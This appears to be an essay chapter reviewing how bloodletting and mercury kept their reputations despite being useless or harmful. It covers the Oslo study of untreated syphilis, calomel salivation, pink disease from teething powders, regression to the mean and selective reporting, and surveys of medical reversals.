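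Sixteenth-century writers either condemned mercury or praised it, according to *Physiological and Therapeutic Properties of Mercury* (1878), a notice of a French thesis on the drug's history. By the end of that century its supporters had won, and nobody opposed its use for syphilis for another two hundred years. Many American doctors gave it up in the nineteenth century. *Mercurial Treatment of Syphilis* (1878) attributes this to herbalists, homeopaths and the profession's own abuse of the drug. It says doctors returned to mercury because the cures they achieved without it turned out to be temporary. This is weak evidence for mercury, because the paper gives no relapse rates with or without it.

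To judge any of these cures, doctors needed to know what happens to untreated patients. A medical journal complained in *The Course and Effects of Syphilis When Untreated by Any Remedies* (1868) that both sides of the mercury dispute had almost forgotten this.

### Boeck's untreated patients in Oslo

The best answer came from Caesar Boeck, who ran the skin department of the university hospital in Oslo. Boeck believed that the body's defences mattered most in syphilis, and that mercury disrupted them but was too weak to wipe out the disease. Few if any of his contemporaries agreed. From 1891 to 1910 his department gave almost no mercury to patients in the early stages, and kept them in hospital until their symptoms had gone, often for months.

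Boeck's successor, Edvin Bruusgaard, followed up 473 of the patients and published the results in 1929. About 64% seemed unharmed by the disease. Critics doubted that such a small part of the original group was representative. They also suspected that some of the "cured" patients had never had syphilis, since Boeck had diagnosed it without blood tests.

A larger follow-up, *The Oslo Study of Untreated Syphilis* (Gjestland, 1955), answered much of this. Gjestland started from 1,404 of Boeck's patients, 446 men and 958 women. Only 3.6 per cent had received any mercury in the early stage, although about 40 per cent had taken potassium iodide, which he did not count as a specific treatment. The diagnoses were probably sound, because Boeck was an expert and had watched the disease develop for months. All but seven patients had gone beyond the first sore to the secondary stage.

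Most of the patients were poor, and the city's Bureau of the Indigents had paid for many of their hospital stays. Gjestland used its ledgers to trace people who had left the hospital forty to sixty years earlier. Nurses visited the survivors, most of them around seventy or older, and took care to keep the reason from relatives. When the study closed in 1951, he had good information on 953 patients, or 68 per cent. They closely resembled the full group in age and sex. He found no sign of later treatment for 83 per cent of them, and under 8 per cent had received anything close to adequate treatment.

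Nearly a quarter of the patients with secondary syphilis had a relapse of the early symptoms. The late damage was less common, and it appeared after a long delay:

| Late damage | Share of patients | Average time from infection to recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Skin, bones and mucous membranes | 15.8% | 11 to 13 years |
| Brain and spinal cord | 6.5% | 20 to 22 years |
| Heart and aorta | 10.4% | 32 to 34 years |

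Gjestland found no late damage in 72 per cent of patients. He knew he must have missed some cases, and estimated that between 60 and 70 per cent, probably closer to 60, went through life with little or no trouble from the disease. Similarly, in an American autopsy study of 198 people with untreated syphilis, Paul Rosahn found no syphilitic damage in 61 per cent.

The infection was still dangerous. Gjestland attributed 15 per cent of the men's deaths and 8 per cent of the women's mainly to syphilis. Death rates from all causes were 53 per cent higher for the men and 63 per cent higher for the women than in the part of the city most of them came from. The deaths he attributed to syphilis explain less than half of that excess. Undiagnosed syphilis may explain some of the rest, and so may poverty, since these patients were probably poorer than their neighbours.

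If Boeck had given all of these patients mercury and it had done nothing, he would still have seen the sores heal in practically everyone, and more than half would have stayed well for life. Most of the failures would have appeared ten to thirty years later, often when the patient was seeing another doctor. A physician could have gone a whole career without seeing evidence against the drug.

Gjestland found only one other group that doctors had deliberately left untreated, the men of the Tuskegee study in Alabama. Boeck withheld mercury because he thought his patients were better off without it, but the doctors in Alabama withheld treatment to observe the course of the disease.

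### Whether mercury acted on the infection

The Oslo study shows why mercury would have looked effective even if it was useless, but the study had no mercury-treated group, so it cannot show that mercury was useless. Some other evidence suggests that the drug did act on the infection.

The best evidence for mercury comes from animals. *The Employment of Arsacetin (Ehrlich) in the Treatment of Syphilis* (Neisser, 1909) describes experiments on monkeys with syphilis. The experimenters treated some of the monkeys with mercury, killed them, and put material from their organs into healthy animals. The healthy animals did not become infected, whereas organs from untreated monkeys almost always passed the disease on. This controlled comparison tested directly whether the infection was still there, so it was a better measure of success than a healed sore. Neisser was also recommending a new arsenic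 drug at the time, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate mercury's benefits. He wrote that the monkeys' doses were not intolerable, but that doesn't establish how often a dose that patients could tolerate would cure them.

*Mercury in Syphilis* (1874) lists second infections among the London surgeon Jonathan Hutchinson's reasons for calling mercury a probable antidote. People who still have syphilis rarely catch it again, so a patient who does has presumably got rid of the first infection. This doesn't show that mercury removed it. Of the 473 untreated patients whom Bruusgaard followed up, 132 had no symptoms and a negative blood test, and some of them had probably cleared the infection on their own.

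The harm from mercury was also easy to mistake for syphilis. Patients treated with mercury and other heavy metals often developed nervous symptoms, which doctors of the time blamed on syphilis of the nervous system, according to *The usefulness of chelation therapy for the remission of symptoms*, a case report on an Italian treated with mercury in 1964. A doctor who made that mistake would have seen a reason to give more mercury.

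So mercury probably did suppress the infection, at least in sufficient doses. We don't know whether it did patients more good than harm, because better drugs replaced it before anyone ran a trial that could have settled the question. On 26 August 1910 doctors in Boeck's own department gave their first injection of salvarsan, an arsenic compound, and his policy of no treatment ended within months. Penicillin followed in the 1940s. A few doctors kept using mercury into the 1960s.

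### Calomel and salivation

Doctors gave calomel for fevers, dysentery and many other complaints, as Rush did in Philadelphia. In large or repeated doses it poisons the patient. The gums swell and bleed, the breath stinks, and saliva pours from the mouth. Doctors called this salivation, or ptyalism, and many tried to cause it.

In *The Remedial Value of Mercury*, an American physician who had trained in Baltimore recalled this practice fifty years later. Doctors gave calomel by mouth and rubbed mercury ointment into the thighs until the patient's gums were sore. Patients usually began to recover as soon as salivation appeared, he wrote, so doctors naturally inferred that the salivation had cured them. He remembered that the wards of his teacher, Professor Potter, stank from the patients' breath, and that the patients lay in rows with swollen faces and "bowls under their chins".

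The inference has the same flaw as Louis's comparison of early and late bleeding. Salivation usually began only after several days of dosing, so patients who salivated had often already survived the worst of the illness. Recovery would therefore tend to follow salivation even if mercury had no effect on the disease.

Salivation showed that mercury was active, since an inert pill would not have caused it or made patients' gums bleed. But this was an effect on the mouth, and doctors took it as evidence of an effect on the fever. Opinion later reversed, at least for syphilis. In 1874 Hutchinson advised doctors to avoid salivation because it forced them to break off a long treatment.

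Most patients survived the poisoning, which made it easier to accept. *Death from Salivation in a Child* (1840) describes a seven-year-old girl in Missouri with dysentery, whose doctor gave her about sixty grains (nearly four grams) of calomel. He kept giving it after her gums had become sore, and she died of the damage to her mouth. The editor who printed the case thought the dose was too high for her age, but added that the doctor had only done what others did "generally, with impunity, but sometimes with fatal effect".

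### Hammond's order of 1863

On 4 May 1863, during the American Civil War, Surgeon General William Hammond removed calomel from the supply table, the list of medicines the US Army stocked for its doctors. In *Calomel and Tartar Emetic Stricken from the Supply Table of the Army*, Hammond cited his medical inspectors' reports of "innumerable cases of profuse salivation" and a fair number of cases of mercurial gangrene, or tissue death. He saw no other way to stop the abuse of calomel. He also removed tartar emetic, an antimony compound that causes vomiting, because army records had "conclusively proved" that patients did as well without it.

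Mercury remained available to army doctors after the order. A letter from Hammond's office, printed in *Calomel and Tartar Emetic as Remedial Agents* (1863), lists seven other mercury preparations still on the supply table, including pills and ointments. It also indicates that doctors could get calomel itself by special requisition.

Many doctors were still furious. A group of them censured the order in the name of the American Medical Association, though *Editorial and Miscellaneous* (1863), which reported this, mocked how few they were. Herbalists and homeopaths, who had long campaigned against mercury, were delighted, which can't have made the order easier for regular doctors to accept. According to *The Use of Calomel in the Army* (1863), conservatives saw the order as an attack on a practice that "the experience of many generations has sanctioned and sanctified". *Calomel and Tartar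 Emetic in the Army* (1863) described the old-school practitioner as someone who had come to trust calomel through "actual experimentation" in daily practice. This meant treating the sick and watching what happened, which is how Patin had come to trust the lancet.

One of the complaints was fair. Hammond had accused army doctors of widespread malpractice, and *Editorial* demanded that he publish the numbers of salivation and gangrene cases, with the hospitals and regiments where they had occurred. Two months after the order, he had not done so. Instead his office sent eminent doctors a questionnaire, which could only show what they believed. It asked how much calomel and tartar emetic they prescribed and whether they thought the two drugs had done more harm than good.

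Hammond had good reason to act, since gangrene of the mouth is serious and does not normally result from camp fever or dysentery. But neither he nor his opponents offered a controlled comparison, though the army had enough sick men for one.

### Teething powders and pink disease

Calomel remained in use longest as a treatment for young children. Parents gave teething powders containing it to babies who were restless or had sore gums, and the powders seemed to work because the teeth eventually came through anyway. An analysis reprinted in *Teething Syrups and Powders* (1870) found that one English brand was 42 per cent calomel and that the rest of the powder appeared to be inert.

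Some small children, mostly between six months and two years old, developed an illness called pink disease, or acrodynia. They became miserable, stopped eating, sweated heavily and hid their eyes from the light. Their hands and feet turned pink and later peeled. The illness lasted from a few weeks to several months, and most of the children recovered, but some died. Doctors did not know the cause. The children also salivated and had sore, swollen gums, as Potter's patients did, and a parent could easily mistake these symptoms for teething and give another powder.

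Josef Warkany, a Viennese paediatrician working in Cincinnati, found the link between mercury and pink disease partly by luck. While studying for a state medical examination that he had to sit as an immigrant, he learned that chronic arsenic poisoning resembles pink disease. In 1945 he had a patient with such symptoms and looked for arsenic. *Of Dreaming on Solid Grounds and Silent Triumphs of One Man* (Wertelecki, 1989) recounts that he found mercury instead. Warkany and his colleague Donald Hubbard published the connection in 1948, and the sources of mercury they identified included teething powders and ointments that mothers put on their nipples, as *Josef Warkany (1902–1992)* explains. European colleagues called the idea "trans-Atlantic madness", although Guido Fanconi in Switzerland published a similar suggestion the same year.

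British officials were slow to accept the evidence against calomel teething powders. In April 1952, the Ministry of Health told Parliament that a report of kidney disease from teething powders was inconclusive (Hansard (1952)). In 1954, one British firm was still selling up to 30 million calomel powders, according to Wertelecki. In January of that year, the only known wholesale manufacturer decided to leave calomel out of its powders, and the Home Secretary told Parliament that he had no power to ban it (Hansard (1954)). The Ministry issued no public warning, but it sent notes to the editors of women's magazines about the possible harm of repeated doses.

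In March 1955 the health minister, Iain Macleod, still said that the degree of association between mercury and pink disease was not clearly established. His reasons were that many children with the disease had no demonstrable history of taking mercury, and that the great majority of children who had taken it showed no sign of the disease (Hansard, 1955).

Both statements may have been true, but they are weak evidence against the link. Parents can forget giving a powder, or not know that an ointment contains mercury. A poison can also cause nearly all cases of a disease while leaving most exposed people well. Smoking causes most lung cancer, for example, yet most smokers never get it. A better test of the link is how much more often exposed children fall ill than unexposed ones. Macleod himself suggested that a few infants might be unusually sensitive to mercury.

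He also reported that, according to death certificates, 64 children under five died of pink disease in 1952 and 1953, and four died of mercury poisoning. Only two certificates mentioned both. But a doctor who did not suspect mercury would not have written it down, so the certificates were unlikely to show the connection.

Family doctors saw too few cases to notice a pattern. *Interim Report on the Pink Disease Survey* describes an inquiry by British general practitioners in 1955 and 1956. The 930 doctors who replied, from Great Britain and Northern Ireland, recalled 189 cases from the previous two years, or about one case per doctor every ten years. The disease had probably been somewhat more common before the manufacturer dropped calomel, but even at several times that rate, a doctor would have seen hundreds of babies thrive on the powders for each one who fell ill.

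To make a proper comparison, 94 general practitioners in the south-west of England agreed to report every new case of pink disease and every child who had taken mercury and stayed well. When the interim report went to press, they had found no children of either kind, although 97 doctors in the same region had recalled 12 cases from the two years before. The survey had apparently started after most of the mercury had gone. The organisers proposed instead to find out when the mercury powders had left the market and compare the number of cases before and after.

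Magill, in *Mercury Poisoning in Children*, describes a "dramatic decline" in reported cases after the withdrawal and very few published cases in the following twenty years. Deaths presumably fell too, since so few children still got the disease, but the evidence Magill cites covers only reported cases. Alison's objection to comparisons with the past applies here too, but the disease almost vanished once the mercury was gone, and Warkany had already found mercury in his patients' urine. As further evidence, Magill describes two children who had mercury poisoning long after the powders had disappeared, one of them with classic pink disease.

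## How a useless treatment earns a good record

The argument's second premise is that the old practices would have built up much the same records even if they had been useless. The histories of bleeding and mercury suggest several ways this could happen. Researchers have since measured some of them and modeled others mathematically.

### Natural recovery and the effect of being treated

*Natural recovery* is improvement that would have happened without any treatment. To measure it, researchers need a group of patients who receive nothing, and few trials include one. A typical drug trial compares the drug with a placebo, an inert imitation such as a sugar pill, so every patient receives one or the other.

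*Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials* (Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2009) collected 37 trials that randomly assigned patients to an active treatment, a placebo or no treatment. The trials covered 2,900 patients and eight conditions, including depression, nausea, insomnia and pain.

On average, the treated patients improved by 1.01 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely patients' scores are spread. The placebo patients improved by 0.44 and the untreated patients by 0.24. So about 24 per cent of the improvement that followed the active treatments would have happened without treatment, and the placebo effect accounted for another 20 per cent. A useless treatment that patients believed in would have seemed more than two-fifths as effective as the active ones.

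Natural recovery varied a lot between conditions. It made up 45 per cent of the improvement in nausea and 35 per cent in depression, while untreated patients with insomnia or obesity hardly changed. The figures for single conditions are rough, because some come from fewer than fifty untreated patients. The untreated patients also knew they were getting nothing, so they may have rated their symptoms as worse. This would make natural recovery look smaller than it was and the placebo effect look larger.

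Bleeding probably had a placebo effect too. *Cases of Poisoning by Opium* quotes a nineteenth-century physician at the Hôtel-Dieu hospital in Paris whose pneumonia patients often arrived convinced they had to be bled. He took two or three ounces of blood, which he considered too little to affect the circulation, and the patients grew calmer and said they felt better. He had not bled anyone heavily for more than ten years, and he thought his results were no worse.

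The physician concluded that a token bleeding could often stop a disease by acting on the patient's mind. His patients' relief is decent evidence of a placebo effect on how they felt. But he apparently had no comparable untreated patients, so he may have credited reassurance with recoveries that would have happened anyway, much as his colleagues credited bleeding.

### Regression to the mean

Some illnesses, such as arthritis and chronic back pain, get better and worse for years without going away. A useless treatment can still earn a good record in these illnesses because of *regression to the mean*, the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one, whatever anyone does in between. Francis Galton described it in the nineteenth century, when he noticed that the children of very tall parents are, on average, shorter than their parents.

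If the measurements have the same mean and spread each time, the expected size of the effect is given by a short formula:

expected next value = mean + *r* × (present value − mean)

Here *r* is the correlation between one measurement and the next. It is 1 if patients keep exactly the same scores, and 0 if today's score is no help in predicting the next one.

Suppose the severity of an illness averages 50 points across all patients and *r* is 0.6. A patient starts treatment at a severity of 70, 20 points above the mean. The expected next value is 50 + 0.6 × 20 = 62, so the patient should improve by 8 points even without treatment.

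This happens because a score of 70 usually reflects both a patient's normal condition and a temporary bad spell, which has often passed by the next measurement. Patients tend to see a doctor during bad spells, so doctors regularly start treatment just before an improvement. A treatment that made every patient 5 points worse would still seem to help by 3 points. Patients who started at 90 would improve by 16 points, so the treatment would seem to work best in the worst cases. A doctor who treated people on their best days would see them get worse, but few people seek treatment then.

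The effect can be very large. Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, tracked the costs of chronically ill members of an American health plan over two years in which the plan ran no programme for their diseases. The most expensive fifth of patients cost an average of $20,000 to $27,000 in the first year, depending on the disease, and $7,000 to $10,000 in the second. The cheapest fifth went from under $300 to between $4,700 and $8,000. If the plan had enrolled its most expensive patients in a programme after the first year, it could have claimed to cut their costs by more than half.

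The formula can also underestimate the effect. Linden examined the 118 untreated people in a study of health coaching. The 34 with the worst physical health scores gained 8.3 points in three months, while the formula predicted a gain of 3.4. The formula is accurate when scores follow a bell curve, but these scores were lopsided.

Companies that sell health programmes still benefit from regression to the mean. *Digital health tools and point solutions* describes vendors who enrol people after a heart attack and count the fall in these patients' costs the next year as savings. According to Linden, firms that manage chronic diseases have long argued for evaluating their programmes without a control group, although they recognised that regression would make their results look better.

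A randomised trial avoids the problem because regression should affect both groups equally. The Camden Coalition in New Jersey ran a well-known programme for patients who had been in hospital at least twice in six months. *Effectiveness of Social Needs Screening and Interventions in Clinical Settings* reports that Finkelstein and colleagues randomly assigned 399 such patients to the programme and 401 to usual care, and found no significant effect on readmissions within 180 days.

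Regression to the mean sometimes explains only part of an improvement. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, gives hospitals a financial incentive to reduce readmissions. *Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* estimates that regression could account for 35 to 48 per cent of the improvement in hospitals with an incentive, depending on the condition. The rest must have had other causes, possibly including the incentive.

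Doctors can reduce the effect by measuring patients several times before deciding whom to treat. Krogsbøll and colleagues found four trials on high blood pressure, including three in which researchers observed patients for four to eight weeks before assigning them to groups. The later changes in those trials were very small. *Not just spontaneous remission* reports that many psychotherapy patients improve between the first screening and the start of treatment. If a therapist compares the final score with the screening score, the treatment gets credit for improvement that came before it began.

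### Other treatments and milder cases

Patients rarely change only one thing at a time. The review *Why do ineffective treatments seem helpful?* notes that the frustration that leads people to a new practitioner may also lead them to eat better, sleep more, exercise or take medicine from someone else. Rush both bled and purged his patients, so even if he had cured one, he could not have told which treatment had worked.

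A harmful treatment can look good if patients receive it along with care that helps them. Suppose 60 of 100 patients would recover at home, and 80 would recover with food and rest in a hospital. If the hospital's doctor also bleeds them, and this kills five who would otherwise have recovered, 75 recover. That is fifteen more than at home, so bleeding seems to have saved fifteen people.

The choice of patients can have a similar effect. Suppose 95 per cent of mild cases and 60 per cent of severe cases recover whatever the doctor does. A doctor with equal numbers of both will see about 78 per cent recover. If nine in ten cases are mild, about 92 per cent will recover. A doctor can get this mix by choosing strong patients, or by diagnosing the disease very freely, as Rush did with yellow fever.

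### Patients who stay silent

A treatment's reputation also depends on who talks about it. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (de Barra, 2014) tested whether people with good results are more likely to tell others about them. People might remember successes better than failures, for example, or be embarrassed to have tried something that did not work.

The first test used Amazon reviews of the book on the Atkins diet, a low-carbohydrate diet that several clinical trials had also studied. Of 1,359 reviews, 587 gave a weight change and a length of time. Of the 69 reviewers who had been on the diet for about six months, 64 (93 per cent) reported losing 10 kg or more. In a trial of the same diet, 19 of 71 participants (27 per cent) had lost that much. The average loss at six months was about 25 kg in the reviews and 7 kg in the trials.

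Fake reviews probably don't explain the gap, because it was about as large in every period from 1996 to 2012. But the silence of people who failed may not explain all of it either. The trial included only premenopausal women, while anyone could write a review. Someone who gave up after two weeks would also be missing from the six-month reviews, whereas a trial's analysis is meant to include everyone enrolled. Readers of the reviews don't hear from people who quit, just as they don't hear from people who failed and kept quiet.

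The second test is less open to exaggeration, since people are unlikely to be mistaken about a pregnancy or to lie about one in a review. de Barra collected 552 reviews of herbal and vitamin products for women trying to conceive, for which there is no strong evidence of benefit. Among reviewers who had used a product for about one menstrual cycle, 53 per cent reported a pregnancy. In a comparison study of German women trying to conceive, 38 per cent became pregnant in the first cycle. The figures for the second cycle were 43 per cent of reviewers and 30 per cent of the German women. For the third they were 37 and 26 per cent, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

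The German women should have had the better results, because the researchers had taught them to identify their fertile days and had excluded couples with known fertility problems. Many reviewers had been trying to conceive for a long time, with a median of one year among those who said how long. So unless the products work very well, women who became pregnant must have been much more likely to write a review.

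To find out whether such reviews influence people, de Barra had roughly a hundred Americans choose between two diet books. One came with three typical Amazon reviews, averaging 4.4 stars, and the other with reviews chosen and edited to match the results of clinical studies, averaging 3.5 stars. People strongly preferred the book with the typical reviews. In two further experiments, more enthusiastic reviews alone made people prefer a book, but reports of larger weight losses without the extra enthusiasm made no difference. The participants did not necessarily want to lose weight, and serious dieters might pay more attention to the numbers.

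One might expect that silence flatters all treatments equally, so that the best treatment still has the best reputation. de Barra shows with a mathematical model that this is not always so. In the model, each outcome *x* has a probability *f*(*x*) of being reported, which rises as the outcome gets better. The reputation of a treatment is the average of the reported outcomes:

reputation = sum of [*x* × share of patients with *x* × *f*(*x*)] ÷ sum of [share of patients with *x* × *f*(*x*)]

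A worse treatment can have a better record when failures go unreported. As an extreme case, suppose two remedies each have a hundred users, and everyone reports their result except those who get worse.

| | Better | Unchanged | Worse | Better, among those who report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy A | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Remedy B | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 of 60 (100%) |

Remedy B helps nobody more than remedy A does, and it leaves twenty more people worse off. Those twenty don't report their results, so B has a perfect reputation. Remedy A keeps them from getting worse, but their lukewarm reports hurt its reputation. De Barra proves that for any treatment, there could be a strictly worse one with a better reputation under some reporting pattern of this kind. The proof doesn't show how often this happens with real treatments.

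A treatment can also look good because the patients it kills are no longer there to be counted. Suppose that, without treatment, 80 of a hundred patients would recover fully and 20 frail ones would survive as invalids. Eighty per cent of the survivors would then be healthy. If bleeding kills 15 of the frail patients, 80 of the 85 survivors are healthy, or 94 per cent. A doctor who judges by the former patients still living in the town would conclude that bleeding works. De Barra suggests that bloodletting, which is especially dangerous to people in poor health, may have gained some of its reputation this way.

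Even patients who do report may not report accurately. Doctors who expect success tend to ask questions that invite the patient to confirm it, and patients who like their doctor may feel obliged to give a favorable answer. *Why do ineffective treatments seem helpful?* describes how the two can convince each other that the treatment has worked, even when the patient has not improved and does not intend to deceive.

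### Remedies that spread by being seen

People also pick up remedies by watching others use them. *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft* (Tanaka, Kendal and Laland, 2009) describes a model in which sick people copy the treatments they see, without judging whether they work. In the model, a treatment that cures quickly is at a disadvantage because its users soon recover and stop using it, which gives others less time to see and copy it.

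The model counts how many new users, or converts, each user wins. In the simplest case, people fall ill once and use the remedy only while they are ill:

converts per user = *a* ÷ (*d* + *h* + *s* + *t*)

Here *a* is the rate at which a sick user wins converts. The denominator contains the four rates at which someone stops being a sick user: death (*d*), giving up the remedy (*h*), natural recovery (*s*) and any extra recovery caused by the remedy (*t*). By default, a sick user wins 12 converts a year, the death rate is 0.024 a year and the natural recovery rate is 6 a year, so an untreated illness lasts two months on average.

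People give up a remedy sooner if they recover slowly. In the model, they give it up at a yearly rate of *h* = 40.17 × e^(−0.5(*s* + *t*)), where *s* is the recovery rate without the remedy and *t* is the increase from the remedy. For a useless remedy, *t* is 0, so *h* is 2 and each user wins 12 ÷ (0.024 + 2 + 6) = 1.50 converts. For a remedy that doubles the speed of recovery, *t* is 6, so *h* falls to 0.10 and each user wins 12 ÷ (0.024 + 0.10 + 6 + 6) = 0.99 converts.

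The useless remedy therefore spreads, while the effective one slowly dies out because each of its users converts slightly fewer than one other person on average. People give up the useless remedy twenty times as readily, but they display it for about 45 days on average, compared with 30 days for the effective one. By the same formula, each user of a harmful remedy that halves the speed of recovery converts an average of 1.00 other people, about as many as each user of the remedy that doubles it.

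These numbers show that a useless remedy can attract more converts than an effective one, but not that it usually does. Tanaka and colleagues chose the constant 40.17 so that a completely useless remedy would attract the most converts. If users gave up four times as readily, the effective remedy would attract 0.97 converts and the useless one 0.86, although both remedies would eventually die out.

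The result also reverses if people go on promoting a remedy after they recover, or if the illness keeps coming back. Applying the model's more general formulas to the same two remedies gives:

| Conditions | Useless remedy | Remedy that doubles the speed of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| One illness, users win converts only while ill | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| One illness, users also win 1.2 converts a year after recovery | 1.9 | 11.3 |
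| Illness returns after six months of health on average, users win converts only while ill | 2.4 | 15.4 |

In the second case, people who use the effective remedy rarely abandon it, so they recommend it for years. In the third, they keep it for the next illness and display it again. The useless remedy therefore has an advantage only under rather special conditions, when the illness is unlikely to return and people mostly stop displaying the remedy once they are well.

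The model also depends on people copying blindly. Tanaka and colleagues defend this assumption by listing what an observer would need to know to do better, including whether the user has the same illness and would have recovered anyway. They concede that if people could strongly favour the treatments that work, only effective ones would spread. This is probably why useless practices are less of a problem with food than with medicine. Hunger doesn't go away without eating, and anyone can see whether a way of finding food brings any in.

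The model seems to fit home remedies better than bloodletting, which physicians usually learned from teachers and books. It may help explain why owners in many countries still treat lame horses by burning their legs, as they have for thousands of years, even though trials found the treatment ineffective.

### Credit for the last remedy tried

*The Cultural Evolution of Medical Technologies* (Hong, 2023) models people who know of two treatments and who all recover eventually. They try one treatment, switch to the other if they have not recovered after a certain time, and credit their recovery to whichever they used last.

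Hong observed this habit among the Nuosu people of southwest China. Many went to a traditional healer after a hospital had failed to help. In interviews they stressed the healer's success and mentioned the hospital only when Hong asked about it.

In the model, each generation first tries the treatments that the previous generation credited, in the same proportions. Let *p* be the share of people who try the better treatment first. Let *A* be the share of its users who recover before they lose patience, and *B* the same share for the worse treatment. Some people start with the better treatment, lose patience and end up crediting the worse one. They make up *p*(1 − *A*) of the population. Others switch the opposite way, and they make up (1 − *p*)(1 − *B*). The shares stop changing when these two groups are equal, which gives:

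*p* = (1 − *B*) ÷ (2 − *A* − *B*)

Suppose people recover in five days on average with the better remedy, and in ten with the other, which is useless and lets the illness run its natural course. Recovery times vary around both averages with a standard deviation of two days. If people wait eight days before switching remedies, 93 per cent of them end up trying the better one first. If they wait four days, only 59 per cent do. If they wait two days, 52 per cent do, so the remedies are almost equally popular even though recovery takes half as long with the better one. Nearly everyone who waits only two days switches before the first remedy has had time to work, so whichever remedy they take second usually gets the credit.

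Hong also ran simulations in which some people had never heard of the alternative. With enough patience, the better treatment could then completely replace the worse one, because people stopped hearing about the worse one.

In this version of the model, a useless treatment can survive beside a better one, but it can't come to dominate as bleeding did, because the better treatment always keeps at least half of the population. Still, the model resembles what physicians did when they bled a patient repeatedly and credited the last bleeding before the recovery.

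### Why people chose bleeding

Natural recovery would have made any harmless remedy look as effective as bleeding, so it cannot explain why people chose bleeding. Miton, Claidière and Mercier (2015) argue in *Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting* that people find bleeding easy to believe in, whether or not it works.

Many unrelated cultures around the world bled patients, for different illnesses and in different ways, according to a large database of anthropological reports. In a sample of 60 cultures chosen to limit the influence of shared ancestry, 15 bled patients. The prestige of Greek and Roman physicians can hardly explain this pattern. A common idea was that the body contained bad blood that had to come out. Most of the cultures with detailed descriptions took blood from the part that hurt, at least sometimes.

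Miton and colleagues then ran three experiments with Americans using transmission chains, in which one person reads a story and retells it from memory, the next person retells that version, and so on. Stories that involved bloodletting survived longer than stories about some other common therapies. When a story placed the cut away from the pain, people tended to move it closer. Cutting near the pain is also the more common practice worldwide. One chain began with a story about an accidental cut and no treatment, and the retellings could turn it into a story about bloodletting.

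The experiments suggest that the idea of bleeding is memorable and comes easily to people. They are weaker evidence about why patients agreed to be bled, because people can remember a story without accepting its advice. The participants may also have known of bloodletting from history, even though their culture no longer practises it. But we know independently of these experiments that the practice spread worldwide, which is hard to explain unless something makes bleeding appealing.

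In terms of Bayes' rule, this appeal raises the prior odds. A physician who already finds bleeding plausible needs little evidence to be convinced, and many patients recover naturally after being bled, which looks like evidence that the treatment works.

### Which mechanisms need natural recovery

In the model of Tanaka and colleagues, the spread of a useless remedy can depend heavily on natural recovery. If the illness never clears up by itself, *s* is 0 and people give up a useless remedy after about nine days. Each user then converts only 0.3 other people, compared with 1.5 for a remedy that cures in two months on average. Hong assumes an illness that clears up by itself, but people can credit a useless treatment even without natural recovery. This happens if they start with an effective treatment, switch before it has had time to act, and credit the cure to the useless one they try last.

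Regression to the mean can make a useless treatment look effective even if the patient never gets well, as long as the measurements fluctuate and treatment starts when they are unusually bad. The fluctuation can even come from the measuring instrument, since an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a lower one even when the patient has not changed.

Selective reporting can happen wherever results vary and people choose which ones to pass on, so it isn't limited to medicine. A computer program doesn't recover naturally as a sick person can, but a researcher who trains a network many times and publishes only the best score is doing much the same thing as the diet reviewers.

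A controlled comparison accounts for natural recovery and regression to the mean because both also occur in the untreated group. It protects against selective reporting only if someone counts every patient and publishes the result whatever it is. Otherwise, people can run ten fair comparisons of a useless treatment and report only the one that came out well.

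## How often established practices fail when tested

Bloodletting and mercury are famous because they failed. They show that a useless or harmful practice can look good for centuries, but not how often a practice that looks good is useless. To find that out, researchers need a sample of practices chosen without regard to whether they worked.

The same problem arises with modern medicine. Howick, Koletsi and colleagues (2022) report in *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective* that some critics consider the well-known cases of harmful treatment exceptional, and point to penicillin and the great rise in life expectancy. Other scholars reply that people may live longer mainly because of better hygiene and greater wealth. Examples can't settle the matter, but several research groups have tried to count how many treatments work.

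### Surveys of medical reversal

A *medical reversal* occurs when a better test shows that an established medical practice is no better than what it replaced or than doing nothing. Replacing a drug that works with a stronger one isn't a reversal.

Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, reviewed all 2,044 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 1,344 examined a medical practice, and 363 of those tested one that doctors already used. The established practice failed in 146 of the 363 (40.2 per cent) and held up in 138 (38.0 per cent). The other 79 were inconclusive.

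One practice that failed was placing stents, small tubes that hold an artery open, in patients with stable heart disease. Stents had become a business worth billions of dollars a year, but for most of these patients they were no better than treatment without them. Medical Xpress' *Researchers identify 146 contemporary medical practices offering no net benefits* (2013) quotes Prasad as saying that 40 per cent of current medical practice had proved to offer no benefits. But the survey covered only practices that had been tested in studies published in one journal, so it doesn't support a claim about all current practice.

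Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, extended the search to two more journals and to later years of the first. They found 3,017 randomised trials of a medical practice, of which 1,644 tested an established one. They counted 415 reversals, then removed 19 that were contradicted by a systematic review, which combines the evidence from many studies. That left 396 reversals, or 24 per cent of the tests of established practices.

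Herrera-Perez and colleagues themselves report 13 per cent, because they divide by all the trials, including those of new treatments. Haslam, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, do the same for cancer journals. They report 64 reversals in 1,542 trials, or 4 per cent, and take this as a sign that most cancer practices have good evidence behind them. But two-thirds of those trials tested new treatments, which can't be reversed because nobody has adopted them yet. Among the 495 trials of established practices, the rate was 13 per cent.

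| Survey | Journals | Tests of established practices | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | One general journal, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 (40%) |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | Three general journals, 2003–2017 | 1,644 | 396 (24%) |
| Haslam and colleagues | Three cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 (13%) |

The reversed cancer practices had been in use for at least nine years at the median, and one of them for at least fifty.

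The rates also depend on what counts as established. Herrera-Perez and colleagues included any practice that appeared in a guideline or that doctors demonstrably used outside trials, even if few did. Reviewers at eLife, which published the survey, asked whether this was too permissive. A rarely used treatment that fails is not much like bloodletting, which nearly every physician believed in.

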